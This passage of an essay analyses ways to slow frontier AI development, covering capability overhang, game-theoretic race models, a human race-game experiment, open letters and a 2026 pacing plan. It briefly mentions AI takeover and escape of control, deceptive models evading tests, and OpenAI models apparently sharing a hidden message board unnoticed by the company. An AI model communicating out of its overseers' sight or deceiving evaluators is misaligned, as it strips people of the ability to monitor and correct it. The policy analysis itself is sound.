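Oliver Habryka, who was inclined to work on buying time, replied that most people who followed Larsen and colleagues' advice would make things worse. He thought that telling people how powerful AGI will be mostly makes them want a part in building it, which brings it closer. Wei Dai makes the same complaint about the plan to build Friendly AI. If Habryka is right, some campaigns for delay speed up AGI instead, and the damage grows in proportion to the number of researchers a delay would have helped.

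Nobody knows how much time would be enough. Amodei would value a year or two, but his own postponement is about six weeks. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a 2025 scenario of AI disaster, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its proposal would slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power among more companies and countries. A group that believes fourteen years are necessary should expect very little from stopping one company.

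Grace gives a reason to want even a short delay that nobody has planned how to use. International relations and public opinion can change in a year, as public opinion did very quickly in February 2020, so people who gain one year might be able to gain another. This seems right, although a year can also bring a government that cares less about safety.

### The jump at the end of a delay

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had a different objection to Grace's essay. He thought slowing AI could make it easier for a misaligned system to take over eventually, because of the overhang that would build up in the meantime. If capabilities then jumped suddenly, people would have missed the intermediate models that might have warned them, and a hostile AI would have more hardware to run on.

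Suppose the best AI score normally rises by 14 points a year, as it has on Epoch AI's index, and every company stops training for a year. If unused chips and methods build up at half the normal rate during the pause, the score quickly jumps by 7 points when training resumes, then rises as before. The dangerous capability arrives six months late instead of twelve, and half a year's progress happens too fast for anyone to study. If chips and methods build up at the full rate, the pause does not delay the capability at all.

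One reply is that an overhang is a side effect of delay, so it would have to be very large to outweigh the benefit of the delay. In this example the overhang cancels half of that benefit, but the pause still helps unless the jump takes the models straight past the point where they become dangerous. A side effect can still be large, so anyone who relies on this reply has to estimate the size of the jump.

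Another reply, from 2023, was that a huge overhang already existed. The final training run of a large language model cost about $40 million, while the biggest technology companies were worth about $1 trillion. They could have made a sudden jump whenever they chose to spend more, so a pause would hardly have added to the danger. This argument was good at the time but is much weaker now. Anthropic alone spent billions on computing in the first half of 2026, so the overhang is smaller, and a pause would add to it.

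The size of the overhang also depends on what a delay restricts. If a rule limits training but not the supply of chips, companies can keep buying chips to serve their customers and use them for training later. A limit on chips leaves fewer to use for training later. A long limit on training might also reduce chip orders, though probably not by much while customers keep paying for AI.

The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, thinks a well-designed slowdown can avoid the overhang. The aim is to move slowly through the critical window, the range of capabilities in which work to reduce risk has the most effect. The proposed method is taxes that governments could adjust as evidence comes in. Unlike a complete stop, a slowdown lets a company keep producing models for people to examine. Six months at half speed delays its progress by three months,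 as much as a three-month stop would.

Grace had also considered the view that fast progress now is safer because it is smoother, and because people should save their restraint for later. She found this plausible but could not say whether it was right. Shah's objection is still a serious one against a pause with a fixed end date and no limit on hardware, but it is much weaker when a group obstructs only one rival. Because the other companies keep training, the field does not build up much unused capacity, but it is also hardly delayed.

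### What people lose by waiting

Advanced AI could do a great deal of good, and a delay would postpone that too. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, which shows how much a short delay can matter. Grace's vaccine example shows that people can hold back a valuable technology for decades, but it also counts against delay, because some of those who died of strep A in that time might have lived if the vaccine had not been held back.

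A year's delay could lose at most about 60 million lives, the number of people who die each year, and only if the AI would have prevented every death. With about eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths. A delay that lowers the risk by one point would therefore be expected to save more people alive today than it could lose. If it lowers the risk by only a tenth of a point, it saves an expected eight million, and a very good medical AI might have saved more in that year.

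This sum leaves out the other benefits AI might bring, such as reducing poverty and non-fatal illness, which count against delay. It also leaves out future generations. Anyone who gives them much weight will accept a long delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction, because future generations still benefit if AI comes later, but not if it kills everyone first. But the philanthropic researcher Nick Beckstead argued in 2015 that advanced AI might protect people from other catastrophes, so getting it sooner would leave them exposed for less time. A delay therefore has to reduce the danger from AI by more than it increases the danger from other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics.

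Grace suspected that people could have both safety and medical progress. Narrow systems for medical research could continue while work on general agents slowed, and they might get more money and staff. She acknowledged that others disagreed, and the two kinds of work are harder to separate when the same general models write software, run laboratory analyses and help to build their successors. Amodei's pacing would sacrifice less than a halt because it would let training continue while allowing time for safety work and outside checks.

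Some opponents of delay fear that a halt to AI would become permanent. Grace found this fear so strange that she did not think she understood the reasoning. She expects delay to end by default, which seems right for any measure aimed at one company, since its competitors would have good reason to continue. Because they would also sell nearly the same products, the public would not lose much if one company were obstructed, but it would not gain much safety either.

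### Stopping one project while the others continue

Suppose that four projects are on course to reach a dangerous capability in months 12, 15, 16 and 24, and that everyone knows this.

| Action | First arrival | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 12 | – |
| Stop the leader for good | Month 15 | 3 months |
| Stop the first two for good | Month 16 | 4 months |
| Run all four at half speed for 6 months | Month 15 | 3 months |
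| Run all four at half speed for 12 months | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Stop the first three for good | Month 24 | 12 months |

Destroying the leading project delays the first arrival by three months. Destroying the second as well adds only one more month, because the third project is only a month behind it. If all four projects instead run at half speed for six months, they make three months of progress in that time, so each arrives three months late. This is the same delay as destroying the leader, without destroying any project.

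If the safety work would be ready in month 18, six months after the leader's original arrival, none of these three measures is enough. Slowing every project to half speed for a year would be just enough. Stopping the first three projects would leave six months to spare, but a group would need most of the powers of a government to permanently shut down three of the world's leading AI companies.

Safety work can be useful before it is finished. If each month of delay removes the same amount of risk, three months remove half as much as six. But some work is useless until it is complete, such as a test that cannot yet distinguish an honest model from a deceptive one. If a group obstructs a rival to gain three months for a six-month project of this kind, it antagonizes the rival and still won't have a usable result when the danger arrives.

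Much of the pessimism about stopping individual companies rests on the same calculation. Grace quotes Yudkowsky as writing that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace doubted that delays had to be so short. Regulation and public distaste have often held technologies back for much longer than a year or two, and she did not accept that the world was full of organisations determined to build something fatal. Both could be right, because Yudkowsky was describing a few companies stopping, while Grace was describing pressure on a whole field.

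The group could also slow the leader in the example without stopping it entirely. If the group slows it by two months, the leader still arrives first, in month 14, and the overall delay is two months. Any slowdown beyond three months harms the rival further without making anyone safer. The leading American companies seem to be close together, so a group could easily harm a rival far more than it helps the world.

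### When the group is one of the projects

Now suppose the safety-focused group is itself the project due in month 15, and the other three are all careless. If the group pauses its own work and does nothing else, it gains no time, because the leader still arrives in month 12. The pause only puts the group further behind.

If the group stops the leader instead, the group takes the lead. It could finish in month 15 and then hold its system back until the next project finishes in month 16, giving the world four extra months. During the last month, the group could study the dangerous system in its own laboratory. That month may be worth several ordinary ones if late research is as valuable as Larsen and colleagues think. Four months is still less than six, however, and during the last one the group would have strong commercial reasons to release its system before the competitor caught up.

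The group would probably say that having a careful developer build the first system matters more than the delay. Suppose that a careless project arriving in month 12 carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, that each month of delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, and that the group's extra care lowers it by another eight. If a group outside the industry stops the leader, and the next project is careless and releases in month 15, the risk from the first system falls to 17 per cent. If the next project is the safety-focused group's own, and it releases in the same month, the risk falls to 9 per cent.

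Eight of those 11 points come from the group's belief that it is more careful than its rival, and any AI company can believe that about itself. If the group is wrong, the risk is 17 per cent, the same as with anyone else in second place, and the group has removed a competitor for its own profit. Even if the group is right, the careless project is still due in month 16, so the eight points last for one month unless that project adopts the group's methods or somebody finds a way to stop it.

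If the group were in the lead, due in month 12, and the other projects' dates were unchanged, it could delay the first arrival by three months just by waiting. If it were in second place and the projects due in months 12 and 16 agreed to wait with it, the first arrival would be in month 24. That is a delay of twelve months, compared with at most four from stopping the leader.

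## Predicting how competitors respond when one is slowed

The calculations so far assumed that when a group slows one project, the others carry on as before, but they may react. A company might skip some safety tests to overtake a leader that has been slowed, while a leader might take more care if its nearest competitor has been slowed. There are few real cases, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models and an experiment in which people played a simple race game.

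### How much care a leader can afford

In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled in 2013, each team gets a random *capability* between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a *safety level*, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

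A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum ability, µ, determines how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by skimping on safety.

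Armstrong and colleagues looked for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount, x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ. Winning is worth se more than losing, where e is the team's enmity, because who wins matters only if the AI works. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has raised the risk of disaster by x, for an average loss of x/2. The gain and the loss are equal when s is µ/(2e). With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, both teams choose a safety level of one half, and half of all races end in disaster. With a µ of 2, both choose complete safety.

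The answer changes if the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the stronger team leads by Δ and chooses a safety level of s, the chance that its AI is safe. The weaker team can overtake only by cutting its own safety level below s − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is slightly less than s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the stronger team can choose a safety level as high as Δ/e and still win. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the winner's AI has only a 30 per cent chance of being safe. If the enmity is 0.5, the chance is 60 per cent.

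In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams skimp more on safety. The table shows the chance of disaster in each of the three versions when µ is 2, calculated from their formulae.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
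| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every column, because a team in a crowded field is less likely to win without cutting corners. The one exception is that extra teams can make the race slightly safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats many others. With µ at 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five.

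Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that the number of firms affects the risk. Firms in their model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous if it arrives.

Knowledge of capabilities also makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that discovers a competitor right behind it drops most of its precautions. This result is uncomfortable now that anyone can test and compare AI companies' released models. However, each team in this model of the race chooses its safety level only once, so no team can use what it knows to hold another to a promise.

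### Two firms that can slow down together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that watch and respond to each other. Each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while the safety threshold rises at its slower rate, g. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits for good.

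In the model, a firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. The firms care only about profit. If they also cared about the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, they would be more willing to slow down.

Suppose the *hazard*, the yearly rate at which disaster occurs, is the same however far the firms are above the threshold. Let g be 0.5 and α − β be 0.2. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of 0.2 a year. If both pace, staying level with the threshold, their profits grow half as fast, but there is no danger. Racing therefore adds 0.1 to the growth rate, so joint pacing is worth more than joint racing when the yearly hazard exceeds (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.1. At that hazard, firms that raced for ten years would have a 63 per cent chance of disaster, so the danger has to be very great before joint pacing is worth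 more.

This sum compares two payoffs. It is not the full equilibrium condition, because neither firm can choose for both, and what a firm does depends on what it expects from the other. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, there are three regions:

- Below a hazard of 0.1, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. A firm that abandons pacing earns at least as much as it would from joint racing, whatever the other firm does, and joint racing already pays better.
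- From 0.1 to 0.25, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would be better off pacing, but one that expects the other to race regardless should race as well.
- Above 0.25, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. A leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if the other firm never did.

The upper limit is (1 − g)α. It uses α instead of α − β because when a firm slows down alone, it loses its own growth and its rival doesn't slow down to offset that loss.

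A safety-focused group has most to gain in the middle region, where the firms' expectations decide the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that tries slowing down against a competitor determined to race ends up only 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced from the start. Reassuring such a leader about its competitor might be enough to persuade it to slow down.

The group can also influence the race without interfering with anyone's project, by speeding up safety research. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the two limits fall by half, to 0.05 and 0.125, so pacing becomes possible at a much lower hazard.

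Pacing also depends on where the firms start. Suppose the hazard is 0.2 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.3 a year. If the two firms are level with each other and above the threshold, they will wait for safety to catch up only if they have overshot by less than about 0.8 years of racing. At that limit, the wait is about a year and seven months. If they have overshot by more, they prefer to keep racing and accept the danger.

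### Progress that rivals cannot see

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a finished model stays in-house for a fixed lag before release, and that it earns money and creates danger only after release. A firm that breaks an arrangement to pace can therefore race for the length of the lag before its rival notices. By then it has gained a lead of (1 − g) times the lag, which it keeps even if the rival races in response.

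With the same numbers as before and a hazard of 0.11, joint pacing can last only if the lag is at most about four months. The limit rises to about eight months at a hazard of 0.12 and to more than four and a half years at 0.2. At 0.25 or above, pacing can last whatever the lag. Ordinary commercial secrecy therefore harms joint pacing most when pacing is only slightly better than racing.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by the same two economists, has a similar result for firms that cannot restart once they stop. If monitoring is too weak, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain. No such equilibrium exists if monitoring is above an exact threshold and both firms are known to be rational.

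This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. Their race is a single sprint, in which a team that learns a rival is close can only respond by cutting corners. When firms can respond to each other over years, a firm that expects its rival to notice cheating has less reason to cheat. A group that hopes for pacing should therefore probably want openness about internal models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest giving outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, a permanent place inside the companies. A group that expects a sprint whatever anyone does has some reason to prefer that competitors know little about each other.

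### What slowing one project does to the others

Neither model lets one firm hinder another, so applying them to obstruction is an inference, not a proven result. When the two teams know each other's capabilities, an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3 give the winner's AI a 30 per cent chance of being safe. If a group slows the weaker team by 0.2, the lead grows to 0.5 and the chance rises to 50 per cent, because the leader has more room for caution. If it slows the stronger team by 0.2 instead, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance falls to 10 per cent, because the smaller lead leaves less room for caution and may provoke corner-cutting.

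Stopping the leader completely does not solve this problem. In the last cell of the table, five teams know every team's capability and the chance of disaster is 67 per cent. If the group removes the leader, the runner-up takes over with an equally thin margin on average, and the risk stays at 67 per cent. If the group instead removes the runner-up, the leader's margin doubles on average and the risk falls to about 38 per cent, though most people who fear a dangerous front-runner would want to remove the leader.

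However, this model assigns no value to extra time. The four projects from the previous section, due in months 12, 15, 16 and 24, illustrate both effects.

| Action | First arrival | Winner's lead over the next project |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 12 | 3 months |
| Stop the leader for good | Month 15 | 1 month |
| Stop the runner-up for good | Month 12 | 4 months |
| Stop the first two for good | Month 16 | 8 months |
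| Run all four at half speed for 6 months | Month 15 | 3 months |

Stopping the leader gains three months of delay but leaves the winner with a lead that is two months shorter. This makes the world worse off if a month that the front-runner spends on caution is worth more than a month and a half of general delay, which could well be the case if late research is as valuable as Larsen and colleagues think. Slowing all four projects to half speed gains the same three months without narrowing the lead.

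All of this assumes that the leader would use its lead to be careful. The teams in the 2013 model all fear a disaster equally, so a leader takes as much care as its lead allows. A reckless leader would not use its lead that way, so narrowing it would not reduce safety. The inference is therefore weakest for reckless rivals, which are the ones people most want to slow.

Obstruction might also make companies more hostile to each other. In the example with a lead of 0.3, doubling the enmity from 0.5 to 1 cuts the chance of a safe AI from 60 per cent to 30, as much as halving the lead would. If a group slows a laggard by unfriendly means, the added enmity could therefore cancel the benefit of the larger lead.

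Other models give less support for slowing a laggard. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, waiting becomes less attractive to the leader when the follower slows down. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a moderately hostile or less capable laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up, but reaches a different result for highly adversarial competitors. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being first is very valuable, this bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is in a middle range. Slowing either side could push the gap out of that range.

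The method of slowing matters as well. Cutting off money or chips reduces a rival's resources, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that firms with more resources always reach AGI sooner. Scarcity would therefore delay AGI, but it might make AGI either more or less likely to be disastrous, depending on the size of the market.

Companies would still face some pressure to rush even if every competitor slowed down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three obstacles to restraint: firms discount the future, part of the hazard falls on others, and firms want to win the contest. Slowing a competitor would mainly reduce the third. A company that heavily discounts the future or cares little about harm to outsiders would have much the same motive to rush without a rival.

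### People in a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a contest. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 choices by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned more. Against an opponent who chose Safe, Unsafe earned 2.4 units and Safe earned 1. Against an opponent who chose Unsafe, Unsafe earned 2 and Safe earned 0.6.

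The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with how often the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the player's group.

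In the tests that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 per cent, and people's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The results for the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, are hard to interpret. This group differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, but a figure caption describes Unsafe play as more common at the higher risks, while the regression estimates indicate that it was less common.

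Players tended to copy their opponents, though this finding came from analyses that the researchers had not planned. In the simpler regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 70 per cent. In the type of regression they had planned to use, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result just missed statistical significance.

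The paper also reports that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but its regressions only weakly support that claim and the paper's title. The most detailed regression estimates that when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates reverse, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. The simpler regressions also show players who were ahead choosing Unsafe slightly more often overall. The estimate of a one-third increase is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant when the regression leaves out the player's first choice.

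Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the pattern to a fear of falling behind, but the game's rules could explain it more simply. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe and collect the higher payment at no risk. A developer trailing in a real AI race would still be at risk, because another developer's disaster could destroy it too.

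Copying the other player was often a good strategy too. If the maximum risk is 60 per cent and the game lasts nine rounds, the expected length, a player facing an opponent who is always safe can expect 59 units from always choosing Safe and about 49 from always choosing Unsafe. Against an opponent who is always unsafe, the figures are about 5 for Safe and 27 for Unsafe. A player who expects the other to choose Unsafe should therefore do the same, as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

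The researchers did not control who fell behind, because a player could do so only by choosing Safe more often than the opponent, and they warn that their estimates do not isolate causes. Players could not hinder each other, so the game can't show how people react to obstruction. The players were ordinary people in a short online game, 44 per cent of them from South Africa, not executives with boards and engineers to consult. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a follow-up in which the players were frontier language models, and they adopted more extreme policies than people had.

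The null result counts against an older theory. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models competitors who imitate whoever does well, in a short race for a large prize where unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast. When the risk of a setback is between about 33 and 78 per cent, unsafe behaviour takes over, even though everyone would do better if all were safe. Above 78 per cent, safe behaviour wins. People facing a 60 per cent risk should therefore have behaved differently from those facing a 90 per cent risk, but they did not. If real companies are as insensitive to the size of the risk, warning them that the danger is greater than they thought may do little, and what they see their competitors do may matter more.

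### Whether a rival will race anyway

People who want to race often argue that their rivals will race whatever they do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this in *Against racing to AGI*, mainly with nations in mind. They start with the payoffs a supporter of racing might assume and then revise them.

| What happens | Payoff on the usual view | Payoff after their objections |
|---|---|---|
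| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer | 3 for the racer |
| One holds back alone | 0 for that side | 0 for that side |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

A mutual race has a lower payoff because it makes several separate disasters more likely, including an AI takeover, misuse of AI by whoever controls it, and a war to stop the winner. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next replaces it, and laws and treaties cannot speed up to match.

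The winner of an AI race may not be able to dominate anyone, which lowers the payoff for racing alone. A country whose AI is one step behind the best may still be able to defend itself, and it can steal or copy the leader's model. Complete domination might require a lead too large for anyone to achieve.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the other side does. This is true only because racing and restraint have the same payoff, 3, if the other side holds back. If the other side races, the payoff is 1 for racing and 0 for restraint. A country that could not influence its rival should therefore race if there were any chance that the rival would.

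The argument therefore depends on how much the country's choice influences the rival's. Suppose the rival is certain to race if the country does. Racing is then worth 1. Restraint is worth 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it doesn't, so restraint has the higher expected value as long as the chance that the rival races anyway is below two-thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact numbers, but the calculation shows that restraint can be sensible even when the rival will probably race.

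They give two reasons to expect some influence. First, a country that races makes its rival more afraid of being dominated and makes mutual restraint look impossible, so predicting a race can help cause one. Second, a country that holds back can use agreements or deterrence to put pressure on a rival that does not. They take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race, because they think such certainty is unrealistic.

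The evidence cited to show that countries were not yet racing in 2025 included modest government investment in frontier AI, researchers who still moved between countries, and leading models that anyone could download. None of this shows that companies were holding back. A safety-focused group facing a single company, with competitors a few months behind, has less reason to hope that its own restraint will lead others to hold back.

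Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use "racing" to mean that a country tries to slow its competitors as well as speed itself up. A group that obstructs a rival may be trying to prevent a race, but the rival could see it as a competitor trying to get ahead. If so, obstruction would make the rival more likely to race, for the same reasons that a competitor's racing would.

### When a pause is in both sides' interest

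*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) models when two self-interested states would voluntarily stop racing to superintelligence. In the model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that pauses takes every precaution. If a state races and wins, its AI has a 15 per cent chance of escaping control. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, especially against a rival that has paused.

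The main variable is the cost of losing control, which they measure against the benefit of winning safely. A cost of 2 means that the loss would be twice as large as the gain. They find four situations:

- In *preemption*, both states race.
- In *trust*, each will pause if it expects the other to, and will race otherwise.
- In *subversion*, the frontrunner pauses but the laggard races to overtake it.
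- In *safe harmony*, both pause.

The next table shows these, calculated from the formulae for a winner-takes-all contest with moderate uncertainty about who will win. In the right-hand column, the frontrunner's advantage gives it a 73 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Situation | Cost of losing control, states level | Cost of losing control, frontrunner ahead |
|---|---|---|
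| Preemption | Below 0.76 | Below 0.70 |
| Trust | 0.76 to 2.16 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Does not occur | 0.70 to 1.57 |
| Safe harmony | Above 2.16 | Above 1.57 |

If extinction is many times worse than winning is good, both states are far into safe harmony and should pause, so it is puzzling that anyone races. Roussel and colleagues answer that states act on the harm they perceive, and cite surveys and open letters as signs that the perceived harm is growing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that this growth may not be enough to make states pause, because officials who find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

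The paper has not been peer reviewed, and some of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model is also very simple. Each state chooses once, no state can choose to race more slowly, and the race ends with the first superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues expect that additional players would make a pause harder to sustain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of an AGI race, also assumes two players, though its main result is said to hold for more.

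In the model, slowing the laggard widens the gap, which makes the frontrunner more willing to pause because it is less afraid of losing, but makes the laggard less willing because racing is now its best chance of catching up. When the cost of losing control is above 1.57, the wider gap helps, since both states will pause without having to trust each other. When the cost is between 0.76 and 1.57, two evenly matched states could have agreed to pause, but a laggard that has been slowed keeps racing while the frontrunner pauses.

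## Slowing by request, agreement or example

In the last section's models, evenly matched competitors may hold back if each expects the other to. A safety-focused group can try to create that expectation without forcing anyone, by asking rivals to slow down, agreeing terms with them, or slowing its own work and hoping they follow. AI companies and their staff tried each of these in 2026, so there is some evidence of how rivals respond.

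### Two open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted companies and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to one quickly. The same limit would apply to every company for the same period, so none would have to stop alone.

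No leading company announced a pause. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company that July. A year after the letter, Anthropic released Claude 3, which outperformed GPT-4 and was by some measures the most capable publicly available system, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*.

The limit would also have held back OpenAI, the company whose consent mattered most, more than its competitors. OpenAI had already built GPT-4, so it would have had to stop improving on its best model, while a company with weaker models could have kept training until it caught up.

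In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. They did not ask any company to slow down. They argued that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so society may need a way to buy time, and it does not have one yet.

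The signatories included Amodei and Pachocki, as well as the chief scientist of Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, according to a headline from The Information that The AI Daily Brief listed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helped make it common knowledge that coordination might be needed. He also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms for it before the government got involved.

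Common knowledge could be valuable even if the government does nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the danger is within a certain range, firms race only because they expect their competitors to. A public statement by senior people at several competitors might weaken that expectation.

Anyone could check the 2023 limit, and it was soon clear that no company had promised to respect it. It will be hard to tell whether the 2026 request has failed, because its signatories set no date and did not define how fast is too fast. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. It also suggests that starting with rules inside the United States may be better than waiting for an international effort.

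The letter's influence is also hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed the same month. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the AI blogger Zvi describes people growing far more alarmed as the details came out. For months, OpenAI had been training models that shared what amounted to a message board, and the company noticed the sharing only after the attack.

### Amodei's plan and its endorsers

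On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed a plan with three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order.

- *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company would give outside experts, such as METR's researchers, lasting access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.
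- *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, whatever its competitors did. Amodei considers them the key to verifying any promise about pace, and Fudenberg and Koh suggested them for much the same reason, so it makes sense to begin with them.

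*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that several of Amodei's competitors endorsed the plan within hours. Microsoft's chief executive followed the next day. They committed to much less than their praise suggested.

| Executive | Response | Commitment reported by 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | None |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need to pace the frontier | Embedded evaluators |
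| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct, with details to work out | None |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | In favour, if a handful of organisations could not control the mechanism | None |

Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) reported that Anthropic was still the only company that had committed in writing to admitting outside auditors, though OpenAI had promised to do the same. Altman also said that before a large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, OpenAI now writes a "safety case" explaining why the run should be safe. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reported that he thought the industry's older safety policies had focused too much on releasing finished models and too little on developing them.

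David Sacks, a former Trump official, was unconvinced. Berkowitz reports that Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he would conclude that they were after "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. This was a reasonable test, and both companies partly met it over the next three months.

The evaluators have not received everything Amodei described. In a review of his second essay, Zvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but says that neither has given them the full access an employee would have, because the companies have intellectual property to protect and broad access is expensive. Agreements like this may well fail gradually, as each company keeps the commitment in name but narrows what it covers.

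### What competition law allows

Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support. Infobae put his position more strongly, saying that companies cannot coordinate without an antitrust exemption from the US government. It also cited a Wired report that OpenAI had been asking lawmakers whether a joint pause would break antitrust law.

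American law has long prohibited competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a pact to postpone new models could closely resemble such an agreement. A good motive may not be enough to defend it. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous work. The court rejected the argument because competitors may not justify a restriction by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Company lawyers would therefore be nervous about an AI pause, although the case does not settle how a judge would treat one.

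Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start earning the public's confidence. He is right about outside auditors and safety cases, which a company can adopt without consulting a competitor. He said OpenAI would need the government's help mainly with international coordination, which leaves out the domestic agreement on pace that worried Amodei.

A company that decides on its own to pause has not made an agreement with anyone, so its legal position is much safer. But an unconditional pause gives competitors little reason to respond, because they benefit whether or not they do. An offer to stop for three months if a competitor does the same would give the competitor a reason to stop, but accepting it would probably create the kind of agreement that the law restricts. A government exemption would help most with offers like this.

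### Leading by example

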